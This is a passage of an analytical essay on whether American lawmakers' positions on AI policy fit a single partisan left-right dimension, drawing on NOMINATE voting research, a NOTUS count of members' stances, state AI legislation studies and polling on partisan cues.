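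A two-dimensional model gives each member of Congress a second coordinate. The classic example of a member who needs one is the Southern Democrat of the 1930s, who voted for Franklin Roosevelt's economic program but against laws to stop lynching, and so has no sensible place on a single line. Poole and Rosenthal (1990) analyzed voting records from 1789 to 1985 in *Patterns of Congressional Voting* and concluded that Congress usually had one main dimension and at times a weaker second one.

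### How to score the fit

A model that predicts 90% of votes correctly may do little better than a guess that every member sided with the majority. On a 60–40 vote, that guess gets 40 members wrong. The usual score, the proportional reduction in error, is the share of those errors that the model eliminates. If the model gets 10 members wrong, its score is (40 − 10)/40 = 0.75. On a 95–5 vote, a model with five errors is right about 95% of members but scores zero, because the guess also makes five errors.

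To score a whole Congress, researchers add up the minority votes on every roll call, subtract all the model's errors and divide by the minority votes. If the model made 10 errors on a 60–40 Senate vote and four on a 52–48 vote, the two votes together would score (30 + 44)/88, or 0.84. Close votes count for more than lopsided ones because they have more minority votes. Another measure, the geometric mean probability, is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave to the votes members actually cast, and a coin toss would score 0.5 on it.

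Poole and colleagues demonstrate the program on the Senate of 1967–69. With one dimension, it classified 80% of votes correctly and reduced errors by 35%. Adding a second dimension raised those figures to 84% and 48%, and raised the geometric mean probability from 0.66 to 0.71. Lister Hill and John Sparkman, both Alabama Democrats, were moderately conservative on the first dimension and near the top of the second, far from most of their party.

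### Objections to the single line

In recent Senates, senators' positions on a single line account for almost all of their votes, and a second dimension adds practically nothing. Aldrich, Montgomery and Sparks (2014) showed in *Polarization and Ideology* that this would happen whether senators disagreed about one subject or fifteen.

The researchers built artificial legislatures of 101 members whose views varied on a known number of separate issues, from one to twenty. In some legislatures the parties did not differ, while in others they stood far apart on one to four issues. The members then voted on random bills, and the researchers fed 525 of the contested votes from each legislature into the program NOMINATE. When the parties were far enough apart on even a few issues, the program found only one or two dimensions, however many issues the members' views varied on. Party predicts votes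 so well in such a legislature that disagreements inside each party cause few prediction errors.

The hidden dimensions reappeared when the researchers analyzed each party separately. Real Senate votes from 1945 to 2010 also gave much weaker support for a single dimension within each party than in both parties combined. Aldrich and colleagues note that civil rights and abortion once lay off the main line and now lie on it. They think the parties may have moved without any change in how members connect the issues to each other. AI could end up on the main line this way too. That would show that the parties disagree about AI, but not that a member's view of data centers helps predict their view of safety tests.

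The agenda control that Cox and McCubbins described can add to the effect. In *Partisan Agenda Control and the Dimensionality of Congress*, Dougherty, Lynch and Madonna (2014) compared measures of party control with measures of one-dimensional voting in the House from 1875 to 1997. They argue that agenda control, largely through the Rules Committee, can make a House with several dimensions look one-dimensional. The committee decides which amendments members may offer to a bill, and amendments are often where a party's internal disagreements would show. In *House Rules Committee Democratic Staff Releases New Report*, the committee's Democrats complain that Speaker Mike Johnson has run one of the most closed Congresses in American history. They are hardly neutral, and their party will have the same reasons to restrict amendments when it controls the committee in January.

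The voting record of Congress as a whole is also a poor guide to lawmakers' positions on one subject. *The Dimensionality of Congressional Voting Reconsidered* examines votes by bill and policy area and finds more than one dimension in most major bills, even in periods when the complete record fits one line. Recorded votes on a dozen amendments to a contested AI bill would therefore be better evidence than thousands of votes on other subjects.

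*The Structure of Political Choices* (Marble and Tyler, 2021) gives the best reply, which is that extra dimensions often fit noise. Marble and Tyler hid a tenth of the votes or survey answers in several collections, fitted models to the rest and checked how well each model predicted the hidden ones. For the Senate of 2005–07, one dimension predicted nearly 90% correctly, about 20 percentage points better than a model that ignored members' positions, and further dimensions added little. For 225 state legislators' answers to 31 survey questions, one dimension predicted about 83% correctly, again more than 20 points better, and extra dimensions made the predictions worse. No committee had filtered the survey questions and no party leader was counting votes, so agenda control can't fully explain why one dimension predicts so well.

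The survey is a weaker answer to Aldrich and colleagues, though. Legislators from two parties that disagree on most of the 31 questions would give answers that fit one line, for the same reason that their votes do. The fit was also looser in a much larger survey of candidates, where one dimension correctly predicted about 75% of answers and a second added roughly two percentage points. All this evidence predates the current debate about AI.

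Marble and Tyler also separate two ideas that scholars often merge. Dimensionality is the number of common scales that people's opinions share, and constraint is how well those scales predict any one opinion. A single scale can be the best description of a group and still predict very little. They found this for American voters in 2012, when adding a position on a line improved correct predictions only from about 62% to 69%. The claim that lawmakers' AI positions fit on one line requires both a single scale and strong constraint. If their positions share one line but most of what they think about audits is idiosyncratic, an advocate who knows where they stand on chatbots still won't know whom to call about audits.

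### Counting positions without votes

Running NOMINATE on AI votes alone isn't practical. By default, the program excludes any member who has cast fewer than 20 votes, and it gives poor estimates when there are few roll calls. Researchers can instead sort members by what they have said and sponsored.

In June 2026, Anusha Mathur of NOTUS, a Washington news outlet, collected public statements and bills from as many members of Congress as possible and classified 256 of the 535 as generally critical of AI, generally positive or mixed. (The party totals of 134 Democrats, 118 Republicans and three independents add up to 255.) Of those classified, nearly 70% of Republicans were positive and nearly 60% of Democrats were critical. Fewer than 15% in each party held the other party's majority view.

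Scoring the count as if it were a vote gives a rough idea of how strong the pattern is. With the percentages at their limits and the mixed members left out, there are about 100 positive members and 97 critical ones. Guessing that everyone is positive gets 97 wrong, while guessing by party gets at most about 37 wrong, a reduction in error of about 0.6. If the mixed members count as misses, the reduction is about 0.4. Party clearly matters, but these figures are well below the near-perfect scores of a single line on recent Senate votes. The comparison is loose because members can hedge in a statement but have to choose in a roll call.

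Mathur emailed every member to ask whether their label was right. Ten members gave interviews and 38 others sent statements. Press officers for Democrats classed as critical wrote and called to say their boss had a more nuanced view, and Mathur moved about a dozen Democrats to the mixed group. One was Dave Min of California, who had warned of "a revolution on our hands" at a roundtable and then sent a statement that also praised AI's innovations. Without these changes, close to 70% of Democrats would have been classed as critical, about the same share as Republicans classed as positive. Only one Democrat classed as positive objected, and the only Republican office to ask for a change wanted a more positive label.

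The revision makes it hard to know what the count measures, though the count still has some value. Min's real view may be closer to his earlier remark or to the statement. Either way, Democrats seem less comfortable criticizing AI than Republicans are supporting it.

A bigger limitation is that Mathur chose beforehand to use a single scale of critical, mixed and positive. The positive examples include an article in which Senator Mike Lee, a Utah Republican, argued for easier permits for AI infrastructure. The critical examples include a warning from Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, about privacy and the executive branch. A senator could consistently hold both views and would land in the mixed group, along with one who wanted fast deployment and mandatory tests and one who had no settled view. The count is therefore good evidence that attitudes to AI match party if they fit one scale,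 but it is no evidence on whether they do.

Votes in state legislatures show the same pattern. Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation*, studied roll calls on state AI bills up to 2022, separating bills that protect consumers from those that promote economic development. Democrats and more liberal legislators were more likely to support the consumer-protection bills. The data end around the time ChatGPT appeared, so the publicity that followed can't explain this difference. Tech Policy Press' *The Politics of AI Innovation in the US States* used keyword searches to find AI bills from 43 states in 2023 and 2024, and again found that Republicans favored light regulation and growth while Democrats favored safeguards.

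Both studies concern consumer protection and regulation in general, so neither shows how legislators would divide over loss of control. The party difference could also vary by subject. Matt Grossmann, who interviewed Parinandi for the Niskanen Center's *Making AI policy* in 2025, observed that AI policy was becoming energy, health, education, foreign and economic policy at once, and lawmakers already have allies and opponents in each of those fields.

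### The 99–1 vote and what came after

One of the best-known votes on AI in Congress was almost unanimous. In May 2025 House Republicans passed a tax and spending bill that would have blocked most state and local AI regulation for ten years. In the Senate, Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, rewrote the ban as a condition for receiving federal broadband money. Seventeen Republican governors wrote to oppose it. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, which protects musicians from AI copies of their voices, negotiated a five-year version with Cruz and then withdrew her support. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 for her amendment to remove the ban. Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote against.

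The 99 votes to remove the ban exaggerate how much senators agreed. Cruz himself voted to remove it because by then it was certain to fail and supporting it would have gained him nothing. NOTUS concluded that criticism had made it nearly impossible for Senate Republicans to keep the proposal. Senators also had different reasons for their votes. Most Democrats wanted states to be able to regulate companies, Blackburn was concerned about children and artists, and some Republicans objected to Washington overriding the states on anything.

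The vote almost certainly does not affect the NOMINATE scores that political scientists use. Voteview, the website that publishes them, drops any roll call on which the losing side has less than 2.5% of the vote. In a Senate of 100, a roll call counts only if the losing side has at least three votes, and Tillis was alone. The rule also excludes the House's 409 to 2 vote on the Take It Down Act, a 2025 law against publishing intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones.

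Poole and colleagues have a good reason to exclude nearly unanimous votes, which provide almost no information about who stands to the left or right of whom. But the rule also means that a subject on which the parties agree contributes nothing to the scores, while every vote they later fight over counts. Someone who judged AI politics from the scores would therefore miss the agreement in the 99–1 vote of July 2025. That vote isn't evidence of a second dimension either, since a nearly unanimous vote fits any number of dimensions equally well.

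Supporters of preemption tried again within months, this time through the annual defense bill, according to an April brief from the Institute for Family Studies (2026), a socially conservative research group. The brief also cites a December 8, 2025, post by David Sacks that called for "One Rulebook for AI". Congress left preemption out of the bill. On December 11, Trump signed Executive Order 14365 against state AI laws. It created a Justice Department task force to challenge those laws in court, told the Commerce Department to identify the ones it considered too burdensome, and put at risk some of the broadband money for states with such laws. It also called for a federal bill to displace state laws, with exceptions for child safety, data center infrastructure and AI that states buy.

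The child-safety exception answered one of the objections that had defeated the ban in July, which suggests that the White House knew its own party was divided. The order also let Trump act without a vote that would have put those divisions on record. In March 2026 the administration sent Congress the legislative framework that AP described. In June a Republican and a Democrat in the House introduced a bill that paired national safety guidelines with preemption of state rules for AI developers. This bargain suggests that safety and preemption are separate questions, because each side gives way on the one it cares about less.

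### Chips, data centers and surveillance

Three other subjects produce alliances that the accelerate-regulate axis doesn't predict.

Republicans who talk about AI often talk about China. Representative Andy Barr of Kentucky described AI to NOTUS as an economic issue, a national security issue and "a China issue". But Republicans disagree about whether American companies should sell advanced chips to Chinese buyers. Sacks favored sales, arguing that they would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology, and in December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip there. Other Republicans want to keep the chips out of China to slow its progress. Senator Jim Banks of Indiana and the Democrat Elizabeth Warren sponsored a measure that would have made chipmakers offer advanced chips to American buyers first. The Senate included it in its 2025 defense bill, but negotiators removed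 it from the final version.

Limits on chip sales restrict companies in the AI industry, so they belong at the regulate end of the axis. Their Republican supporters want to win a race with China, which is also why other Republicans want fewer rules at home. Some supporters of the chip limits also oppose new rules on American developers. They are near Warren on one vote and far from her on the next, so no single point on the line can represent both votes.

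On data centers, Senator Alan Armstrong, an Oklahoma Republican, told NOTUS that some Democrats were convincing themselves that AI was driving up utility bills. Josh Hawley, also a Republican, shares the worry and joined Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, on legislation to protect households from those increases. Bernie Sanders wants to temporarily halt all data center construction, but not all Democrats agree with him. Most voters in both parties oppose data centers near their homes.

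The clearest recorded vote was about intelligence surveillance, not AI. In April 2024 the House considered whether the government should need a warrant to search for Americans' messages in data that it collects while spying on foreigners. The proposal failed on a 212 to 212 tie. Republicans voted 128 to 86 in favor, and Democrats voted 126 to 84 against. Guessing each vote from the member's party would have produced 170 errors, compared with 212 for a guess that ignored party, a reduction of only about 20 percent. The vote is relevant to AI because software that can read millions of messages makes the collected data far more useful. Lee and Wyden, NOTUS' examples of opposite attitudes to AI, have worked together for years on bills to restrict government surveillance.

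| Issue | On one side | On the other | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on state AI laws, 2025 | Blackburn, Hawley, Republican governors, Democrats | Cruz, House Republican leaders, the White House | The Senate removed the ban, 99–1 |
| Chip sales to China | Banks, Warren, Republican China hawks, many Democrats | Trump, Sacks, Nvidia | The final 2025 defense bill left out the limits |
| Data centers | Hawley with Blumenthal on electricity bills; Sanders on a moratorium; local opponents from both parties | Trump, Armstrong and most Republicans in Congress, some centrist Democrats | Bills in Congress and fights in states and towns |
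| Warrants for searches of Americans' messages | Lee, Wyden, libertarian Republicans, progressive Democrats | Intelligence committee leaders from both parties | The House split 212–212 in 2024 |

### Factions inside each party

The alliances are easier to understand as the work of factions, most of which formed around issues older than AI. The largest Republican group wants little federal involvement in AI. Representative Tom McClintock of California told NOTUS that the less the government is involved, the better, and Representative Vince Fong praised Trump's leadership on AI as critical. Its members support preemption and fast construction, but not all of them oppose every rule. None of the Republicans Mathur interviewed opposed all regulation, and Trump himself had ordered some extra oversight of AI companies shortly before the count appeared.

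Social conservatives and economic populists in the Republican Party, such as Blackburn and Hawley, distrust technology companies and worry about children, workers and artists. China hawks care most about chips and security. Other Republicans, including several governors, defend states' powers on principle. These groups overlap, and the party can seem united when a vote concerns only the interests of its pro-industry members. A proposal that would take power from the states and benefit big technology companies, such as the moratorium on state AI laws, sets most of the other groups against those members.

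Some Democrats are economic populists too. Representative Chellie Pingree of Maine said that constituents who lose their jobs will ask what she is doing about it, and Greg Landsman of Ohio talked about concentrated wealth, the cost of data centers and chatbots that say dangerous things to children. Brian Chen of Data & Society, a research institute, thinks the party has every reason to go further. He told NOTUS that AI can look like an attack on organized labor, that data centers have large ecological effects, and that technology leaders tied themselves to Trump by attending his inauguration. Other Democrats hesitate because they want the industry in their states, fear falling behind China or, as Darrell West of the Brookings Institution suggested, need campaign money.

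Part of the American left dislikes AI and also doubts that it will ever be very capable. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* cites, among others, the novelist Cory Doctorow, who calls AI a "spicy autocomplete machine", and several magazines that treat language models as devices for predicting the next word. The article concludes that the left, apart from Sanders and a few others, has ceded the debate about advanced AI to the right. A person who sees chatbots this way may support strict rules on copyright, energy use and layoffs but have no reason to support tests for loss of control. On Mathur's scale, this person and Sanders would both be critical.

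### Would a populist scale explain the exceptions?

Hawley and Sanders agree on some AI issues, as do Banks and Warren. These agreements may reflect a second dimension, which runs from populists, who distrust powerful insiders, to members who trust established companies and officials. This dimension explains the data center debate reasonably well, since local opponents from both parties face technology companies and the politicians who want their investment. It also explains much of the campaign against the moratorium, but not the final vote, which was 99–1 and left almost no division to explain.

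A populist scale fits the debate over chips badly. Supporters of export limits include China hawks with conventional views on national security, who aren't outsiders, while Trump, who leads the country's most successful populist movement, is on the other side. The surveillance vote on warrants did put outsiders in both parties against the leaders of the intelligence committees, but Lee distrusts government, while Hawley and Sanders mainly distrust companies. Someone who distrusts government has a good reason to require warrants and an equally good one to oppose a federal agency that licenses AI models. The populist scale would therefore have to be split into at least two, one for distrust of government and one for distrust of companies.

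A second dimension in NOMINATE's sense also requires the same members to keep voting together, as Southern Democrats did for decades on many kinds of bills. On AI, the pairs change with the subject, with Hawley and Blumenthal working together on electricity, Banks and Warren on chips, and Lee and Wyden on surveillance. Much of this could be idiosyncratic in Marble and Tyler's terms, with each member following particular local interests and convictions. Analyzing enough contested votes within each party would show whether these members form a lasting second group or only a series of temporary partnerships.

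A populist scale also wouldn't necessarily separate members who worry about severe harm from those who don't. In a November 2025 video caption, Sanders wrote that AI isn't inherently bad and that the question is "WHO controls it & for what purpose?" If that were his only worry, public ownership of the same models might satisfy him, but it would not address the risk of humans losing control of them.

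Experts disagree along other lines. Kapoor and colleagues chart views of AI by how great its potential looks and how large the obstacles to its effects look. They attribute to many AI company leaders the view that the potential is great, the obstacles are small, and superintelligence will transform society by itself. Some of these leaders expect a century of progress within a few years. The researchers also see great potential but larger obstacles, and they expect AI to change a great deal at a pace set by people and organizations.

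Neither axis measures how much regulation someone wants. Trump and Sanders, who disagree completely about superintelligence, would both be near the top of the chart because both treat it as something worth fighting over. Doctorow would be near the bottom. Kapoor and colleagues want serious reform of institutions and a wide range of defenses against AI's risks. Alignment, which means making systems pursue the aims their makers intend, is only one of these defenses, and they consider society's resilience the most neglected. A senator who agreed with them might support spending on cybersecurity and disease surveillance before a licensing law, and Mathur would probably have to class that senator as mixed.

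The three researchers published the chart to announce a new non-profit, STABL, and placed themselves in the quadrant they think others neglect. The chart presents their argument, and they didn't survey experts, let alone members of Congress. It does suggest asking what lawmakers expect AI to become, which Mathur's count leaves out. Two members may both vote against mandatory tests because one thinks the danger is imaginary and the other thinks China will build advanced AI first. New evidence about what the models can do might change the first member's vote without affecting the second's.

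## How AI became attached to the parties

The party of a member of Congress now predicts fairly well whether they welcome AI or worry about it. Party predicted this much less well before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. The best evidence on that earlier period comes from the states, which considered more than 150 AI bills between 2019 and 2022 while Congress did little. For *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) surveyed state legislators and followed several bills from first hearing to final vote to see why some became party fights and others passed easily.

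### What state legislators wanted in early 2022

In December 2021 the researchers emailed all 7,355 state legislators. Only 129 offices in 44 states replied, a little under 2%. Of these, 96% wanted AI managed carefully, and 65% thought it better to start regulating it immediately than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties on that question. The parties disagreed about how to regulate AI and about particular uses of it.

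| Answer | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| AI's social and ethical risks are a major concern | 76% | 70% |
| Would support a data privacy law | 70% | 61% |
| Prefer formal government regulation | 67% | 38% |
| More risk than benefit in police use | 51% | 18% |
| More risk than benefit in autonomous weapons | 65% | 29% |
| More risk than benefit in automating jobs | 30% | 18% |
| More risk than benefit in recommendation software | 53% | 48% |
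| More risk than benefit in self-driving cars | 28% | 31% |

Democrats and Republicans were close on self-driving cars and recommendation software, which they had not fought over before, and far apart on policing and weapons. Asked about regulation, most of the remaining Republicans (53%) wanted government to monitor companies and offer incentives without formal rules, and only 8% thought companies should regulate themselves. Trump has since encouraged what AP calls "self-policing" by the industry, which is close to the option the fewest Republican legislators chose.

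About 43 of the respondents were Democrats and 84 were Republicans. With groups this small, a gap of less than about 17 percentage points could easily be due to chance. The gaps on formal regulation, policing and weapons are much larger, but the lack of a gap on whether to regulate immediately rules out only a large difference between the parties. Legislators who answer a survey about AI are probably also more interested in the subject than their colleagues.

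Jacobson and colleagues then ran a principal component analysis on the 91 legislators who had answered all the necessary questions, with party included as one of the 12 items. The strongest direction, which ran from favoring innovation to favoring ethics and regulation, accounted for 53.9% of the variation and had little to do with party. Party showed up mainly in the second direction, which accounted for another 21%. These legislators' views on AI therefore varied mainly along one scale, close to the accelerate-regulate axis but distinct from party. Most of the 12 items were different wordings of the question of whether AI needs caution, which makes a strong first direction likely. The weak link with party is more informative, because the choice of questions would not have produced it.

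### Four ways a bill becomes partisan

Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff name four features of a bill that can set off a party fight, which they call partisan triggers.

1. (Problem definition) This is what supporters say is wrong. "Nobody can see how this software decides" is a new complaint. "This software discriminates against Black applicants" reopens an argument that the parties have had for decades.
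2. (Policy tool) A law can make a company tell people that it uses AI, make it report data, or stop it from using a system at all. Democrats tend to accept the stricter tools and Republicans the lighter ones.
3. (Stakeholders) These are the people and groups who testify. Legislators recognize a civil rights group or a chamber of commerce and draw conclusions about whose bill it is. Republicans in the survey ranked private companies much higher than Democrats did as people to listen to. On ethical questions, though, both parties on average put academics second out of seven groups.
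4. (Policy area) Criminal justice, insurance and education each have their own committees, lobbyists and customary arguments. Political scientists call such an area a policy subsystem. An AI bill that lands in one inherits its quarrels.

AI touches so many policy areas that a bill's sponsors can often choose where to put it. A rule on face-recognition software could be a policing bill, a privacy bill or a schools bill. The researchers call this choice "subsystem shopping", or placing an issue in the policy area where it meets the least resistance. It resembles the older idea of venue shopping, in which advocates choose between institutions, such as a court and a legislature. Subsystem shopping can happen within a single legislature because it changes the subject that members think they are voting on.

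### From Idaho to Colorado

In 2019 Idaho became the first state to regulate the software that courts use to estimate whether a defendant is safe to release before trial. Representative Chaney, a Republican, sponsored the bill, and much of the drafting help came from the American Bail Coalition, whose members insure bail and lose business when software helps judges release people without it. The first version required proof that the software was free of bias. A fellow legislator denied that there was bias along lines such as nationality. A lawyer for the state's criminal defense attorneys, who thought the bail system itself was unfair to the poor, called the bill "a solution in search of a problem".

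Chaney and the coalition's director, Jeff Clayton, then stopped trying to prove bias and complained instead that nobody could see how much weight the software gave to each factor. A representative of the American Civil Liberties Union reminded the committee of a 2017 lawsuit over algorithms that Idaho had used to make Medicaid decisions. The reminder won over some doubters, because the bill now seemed to be about government's use of software in general rather than about crime. The committee had passed the bill only narrowly, but both chambers passed it unanimously after an amendment removed the requirement to prove the software was free of bias and kept the requirement to make its documents public, including trade secrets.

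The same year, Illinois, where Democrats had a supermajority, passed a law requiring employers to tell job applicants when software would assess their video interviews and to get their consent. Republicans were comfortable with this, and the Chamber of Commerce registered its support. Representative Flowers, a Democrat, worried that notice would do little about racial discrimination and would give employers cover to use the software. In 2021 the legislature considered an amendment to address that problem. A company that relied only on AI to decide whom to interview in person would have to report the race and ethnicity of its applicants and hires to the state. Representative Wheeler, a Republican, defended the amendment as "dipping our toe in the water", with no fee or certification. A small group of Republicans in each chamber still voted against it as a burden on business.

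Also in 2021, Colorado's Democratic majority passed a law on AI in insurance pricing on a party-line vote. It required insurers to test their systems for discrimination and report the results, but had no enforcement. Ten insurance associations, two chambers of commerce and two insurance agents opposed the bill or asked for sweeping exemptions. Twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it, and no academic testified.

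A year later, the same state took up a stricter bill that stopped police and public schools from buying new facial recognition systems until a working group had developed rules. Six academics supported it, and only a trade group and Clearview AI, which sells the technology, spoke against it. A police chiefs' association also favored a pause. Several Republicans who had fought the insurance bill voted for this one. Putting schools and police in the same bill had kept it from becoming another fight about crime.

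The Colorado pair shows that a stricter law does not always lose more Republican votes. But every trigger changed between the two bills, so comparing them can't show which one mattered. A simpler explanation is that the insurance law restricted private companies while the facial recognition law restricted the government, which Republicans may be happier to do under any framing. The two Illinois laws are a closer comparison because they share a state and a subject, but the problem and the tool changed together.

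Jacobson and colleagues studied only laws that passed, so their sample excludes any bill that party conflict killed. Of the 19 AI measures that states enacted in those years, six regulated anything, and the researchers studied five of them, treating the two in Illinois as one case. Colorado's insurance bill survived a party-line vote because Democrats controlled the legislature. In a divided legislature, it would have failed, and the study would have had one fewer partisan case. The cases therefore help explain how conflict starts but are a poor guide to how often it does. They also involve no frontier models, and the researchers warn that agreement on a weak policy tool may be a "pseudo-consensus" that breaks when someone proposes a strong one.

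Even so, these cases should have encouraged people worried about severe harm. Losing control of an AI system is a new problem, separate from old arguments about race or policing. A law requiring companies to assess the risks of certain AI products was the second most popular in the survey, with 45% support and no significant difference between the parties. A safety law limited to these issues might have avoided becoming partisan.

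### The national parties choose sides

Congress started in a similar way. Representative Seth Magaziner, a Rhode Island Democrat, told NOTUS that in 2023 Nancy Pelosi, who had just stepped down as House speaker, called AI the most important issue Congress would face. That May, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked a Senate Judiciary panel to regulate his industry and got a friendly hearing. Senators and witnesses discussed licenses and audits. In 2024, House leaders of both parties appointed a task force of 12 Republicans and 12 Democrats. Its report, published that December, made more than 80 recommendations in about 250 pages. Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat who served on the task force, recalls that all 24 members endorsed the ideas.

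The task force may have been a larger example of pseudo-consensus. *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025* (2025), by an analyst at the free-market R Street Institute who testified at several hearings, says the task force's report often kept to generalities and left important details for later, including who should be liable for damage and how far preemption should go. Similar disagreements had already blocked privacy legislation that both parties said they wanted.

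Trump returned to office in January 2025 and immediately repealed President Joe Biden's executive order on AI. In February, Vice President JD Vance told an international summit in Paris that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety, the theme of an earlier summit. The administration also renamed the AI Safety Institute, which Biden's officials had set up to evaluate advanced models, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In May, a Senate committee held a hearing titled "Winning the AI Race", where Altman said that requiring approval before release would be "disastrous".

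The R Street Institute describes the difference between the 2023 and 2025 hearings as a change of mood in Congress. Some of the difference came from a change of majority, since Democrats ran the first hearing and Republicans the second. But all four triggers had shifted. The problem was now losing a race with China, the favored tool had changed from licenses to voluntary standards, the leading company had stopped asking for strict rules, and the subject had moved from the Judiciary Committee to the Commerce Committee.

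Biden's order had also put reporting on tests of the most powerful models into the same document as civil rights, workers' interests and privacy, subjects on which the parties were already divided. In Idaho, by contrast, dropping the argument about bias had saved a transparency law. When Trump repealed Biden's order, the reporting on tests ended along with the rest. He might well have repealed a narrower order too, simply because it was Biden's.

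Magaziner thinks the president's decision to take a hands-off approach "really set things back in Congress". A president can have this effect by giving a partisan cue, a signal from a party or its leaders about which side of an issue their supporters should take. Before 2025, a Republican who knew little about AI had no settled party position to adopt.

The partisan cue became much stronger in September 2026, after an AI researcher, Jacob Coxon, quit with a public warning and the heads of several labs called for a slower pace. Trump blamed Democrats for an "AI Hoax", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Americans want AI safety, Trump doesn’t. Guess who’s winning* (2026), an opinion column that sides with the warnings. Vance called the labs' requests for regulation a "Trojan horse". CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026) reports that Trump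 answered calls for guardrails by saying the country needs only a "SMART PRESIDENT".

Not all Republican politicians followed Trump's lead. *Thune sees role for Congress on AI* (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026) quotes the Senate's Republican leader, John Thune, as saying of rules for frontier models, "Guardrails there make sense to me." More than a dozen Republican lawmakers told the news channel MS NOW that they took AI's risks seriously, according to Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026). ABC News' *Trump breaks with many Republican midterm candidates, voters on key tech issues* (2026) reports similar disagreement among Republican candidates in that autumn's midterms. Taking a risk seriously in an interview is much easier than voting against a president of one's own party, but these remarks show that Trump's position hadn't settled the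 matter even among politicians, whose careers depend on noticing such cues.

### Whether the cue moves voters

To measure how a cue affects voters, a researcher would describe the same safety law to several randomly assigned groups. One group would hear that Trump opposes it, another that Democratic leaders support it, and a third no names. Experiments on AI in 2025 and 2026 have mostly varied the argument rather than the name attached to it.

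*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports a late 2024 survey of 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Most of them read a statement by a fictitious politician with no party. The optimistic version promised new jobs and support for AI, the pessimistic one warned of job losses and promised to protect workers, and the balanced one combined the two. In a control group that read nothing, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised that share by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one raised it by 4.0, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6.

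The statements also brought people's views closer together, because the pessimistic one had more effect on people who had been positive about the technology and the optimistic one on people who had been negative. Reading an optimistic or balanced statement made people about 3 points less willing to sign a petition about AI. Battiston and colleagues think this helps explain why politicians have avoided the subject, since parties look for issues that divide and mobilize voters.

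The result probably would not hold if the politician had a party label. Nobody could dismiss the fictitious politician as a member of the other side, and the statements were about jobs and automation, not severe harm. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) tested environmental arguments on 2,142 Americans. People who read that AI helps the environment became less supportive of regulating AI and more supportive of subsidies. Public opinion on AI rules therefore responds to arguments, but neither experiment tested an argument from Trump.

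Evidence from trade policy suggests that party labels would affect support for AI laws. Ma and Miles (2025) described a hypothetical free trade agreement to Americans and varied at random which party supported it. Support fell significantly when people heard that their own party opposed the agreement or that the other party favored it. If AI works the same way, Democratic sponsorship alone could lead some Republican voters to reject a testing law whose contents they would have liked.

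The closest thing to such a test on AI is a December 2025 poll by Demand Progress (2025), a progressive advocacy group. In a question that named no politician, 57% of Democrats sided against a bill to stop states from regulating AI. A later question named Trump and some Republicans as the bill's main backers, and 71% of Democrats wanted their leaders to oppose it. Trump's name may explain the difference, but the second question was about what party leaders should do, and people may answer that differently from a question about their own view.

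Other polls suggest that Republicans have only partly adopted Trump's position. In the Institute for Family Studies' *New poll shows Americans overwhelmingly oppose federal preemption of state AI regulations* (November 2025), 43% of Trump voters opposed using a military spending bill to block state AI laws, although the White House had signaled support for preemption. *Trump and AI* (2026) polled 1,007 likely voters online on September 15 and 16, the week of the argument over the "hoax". Among Republicans, 77% approved of Trump's performance as president, but only 40% approved of his handling of AI. On AI, 73% prioritized safety and 18% prioritized innovation.

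That poll left "safety" undefined, so some respondents may have been thinking of children or privacy. It is more revealing that 42% of Republicans weren't sure about Trump's handling of AI, while only 18% disapproved. A repeated cue could still persuade those who weren't sure.

Voters may also not know which party holds which position on AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked Americans whether Kamala Harris, the Democrat Trump defeated in 2024, would have handled various issues better than he had. On AI regulation, 24% said she would have done about the same, a higher share than gave that answer for any other policy area. In June 2025, the Pew Research Center (2025) found that 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life.

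Republicans and Democrats had similar views of AI companies in 2024, but by 2026 Republicans had become more favorable and Democrats much less favorable, according to a poll covered by The Washington Times (2026). Beliefs about who gains and loses economically from AI also line up with party preferences, according to a survey of about 6,000 Americans and Canadians by Sophie Borwein and colleagues, described in *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026). The answers fell into four sets of beliefs. People who saw AI as a threat wanted policies to delay or stop job losses, while optimists wanted policies to help workers adapt. Borwein and colleagues thought politicians could easily exploit the existing partisan division.

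These results are compatible because voters in both parties worry about AI but are starting to disagree about the companies and about who will pay for the changes. Politicians divided first and voters are following unevenly, the order that Carmines and Stimson's theory of issue evolution predicts. The theory leaves open whether worries about severe harm will also split along party lines.

### The climate precedent

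Trump compared the warnings about AI to those about climate change, calling them "reminiscent of their Global Warming Scam". Climate change is the best-known case of a technical, long-term danger that American politicians first treated as a shared problem and later divided over.

In 1988 the Republican presidential candidate, George H. W. Bush, promised to use the power of the White House against the greenhouse effect. As president he signed the United Nations climate treaty in 1992, and the Senate approved it. In July 1997 the Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any new agreement that exempted developing countries or seriously harmed the American economy. The Clinton administration still signed the Kyoto Protocol the next year but never sent it to the Senate, and President George W. Bush rejected it in 2001. By 2009, when the House voted 219 to 212 to limit greenhouse gas emissions through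 tradable permits, only 8 Republicans supported the bill and 44 Democrats opposed it. The Senate never voted on it.

Voters' views changed more slowly. In Gallup polls from the late 1990s, about half of each party thought the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2008, roughly three-quarters of Democrats did, compared with about two-fifths of Republicans.

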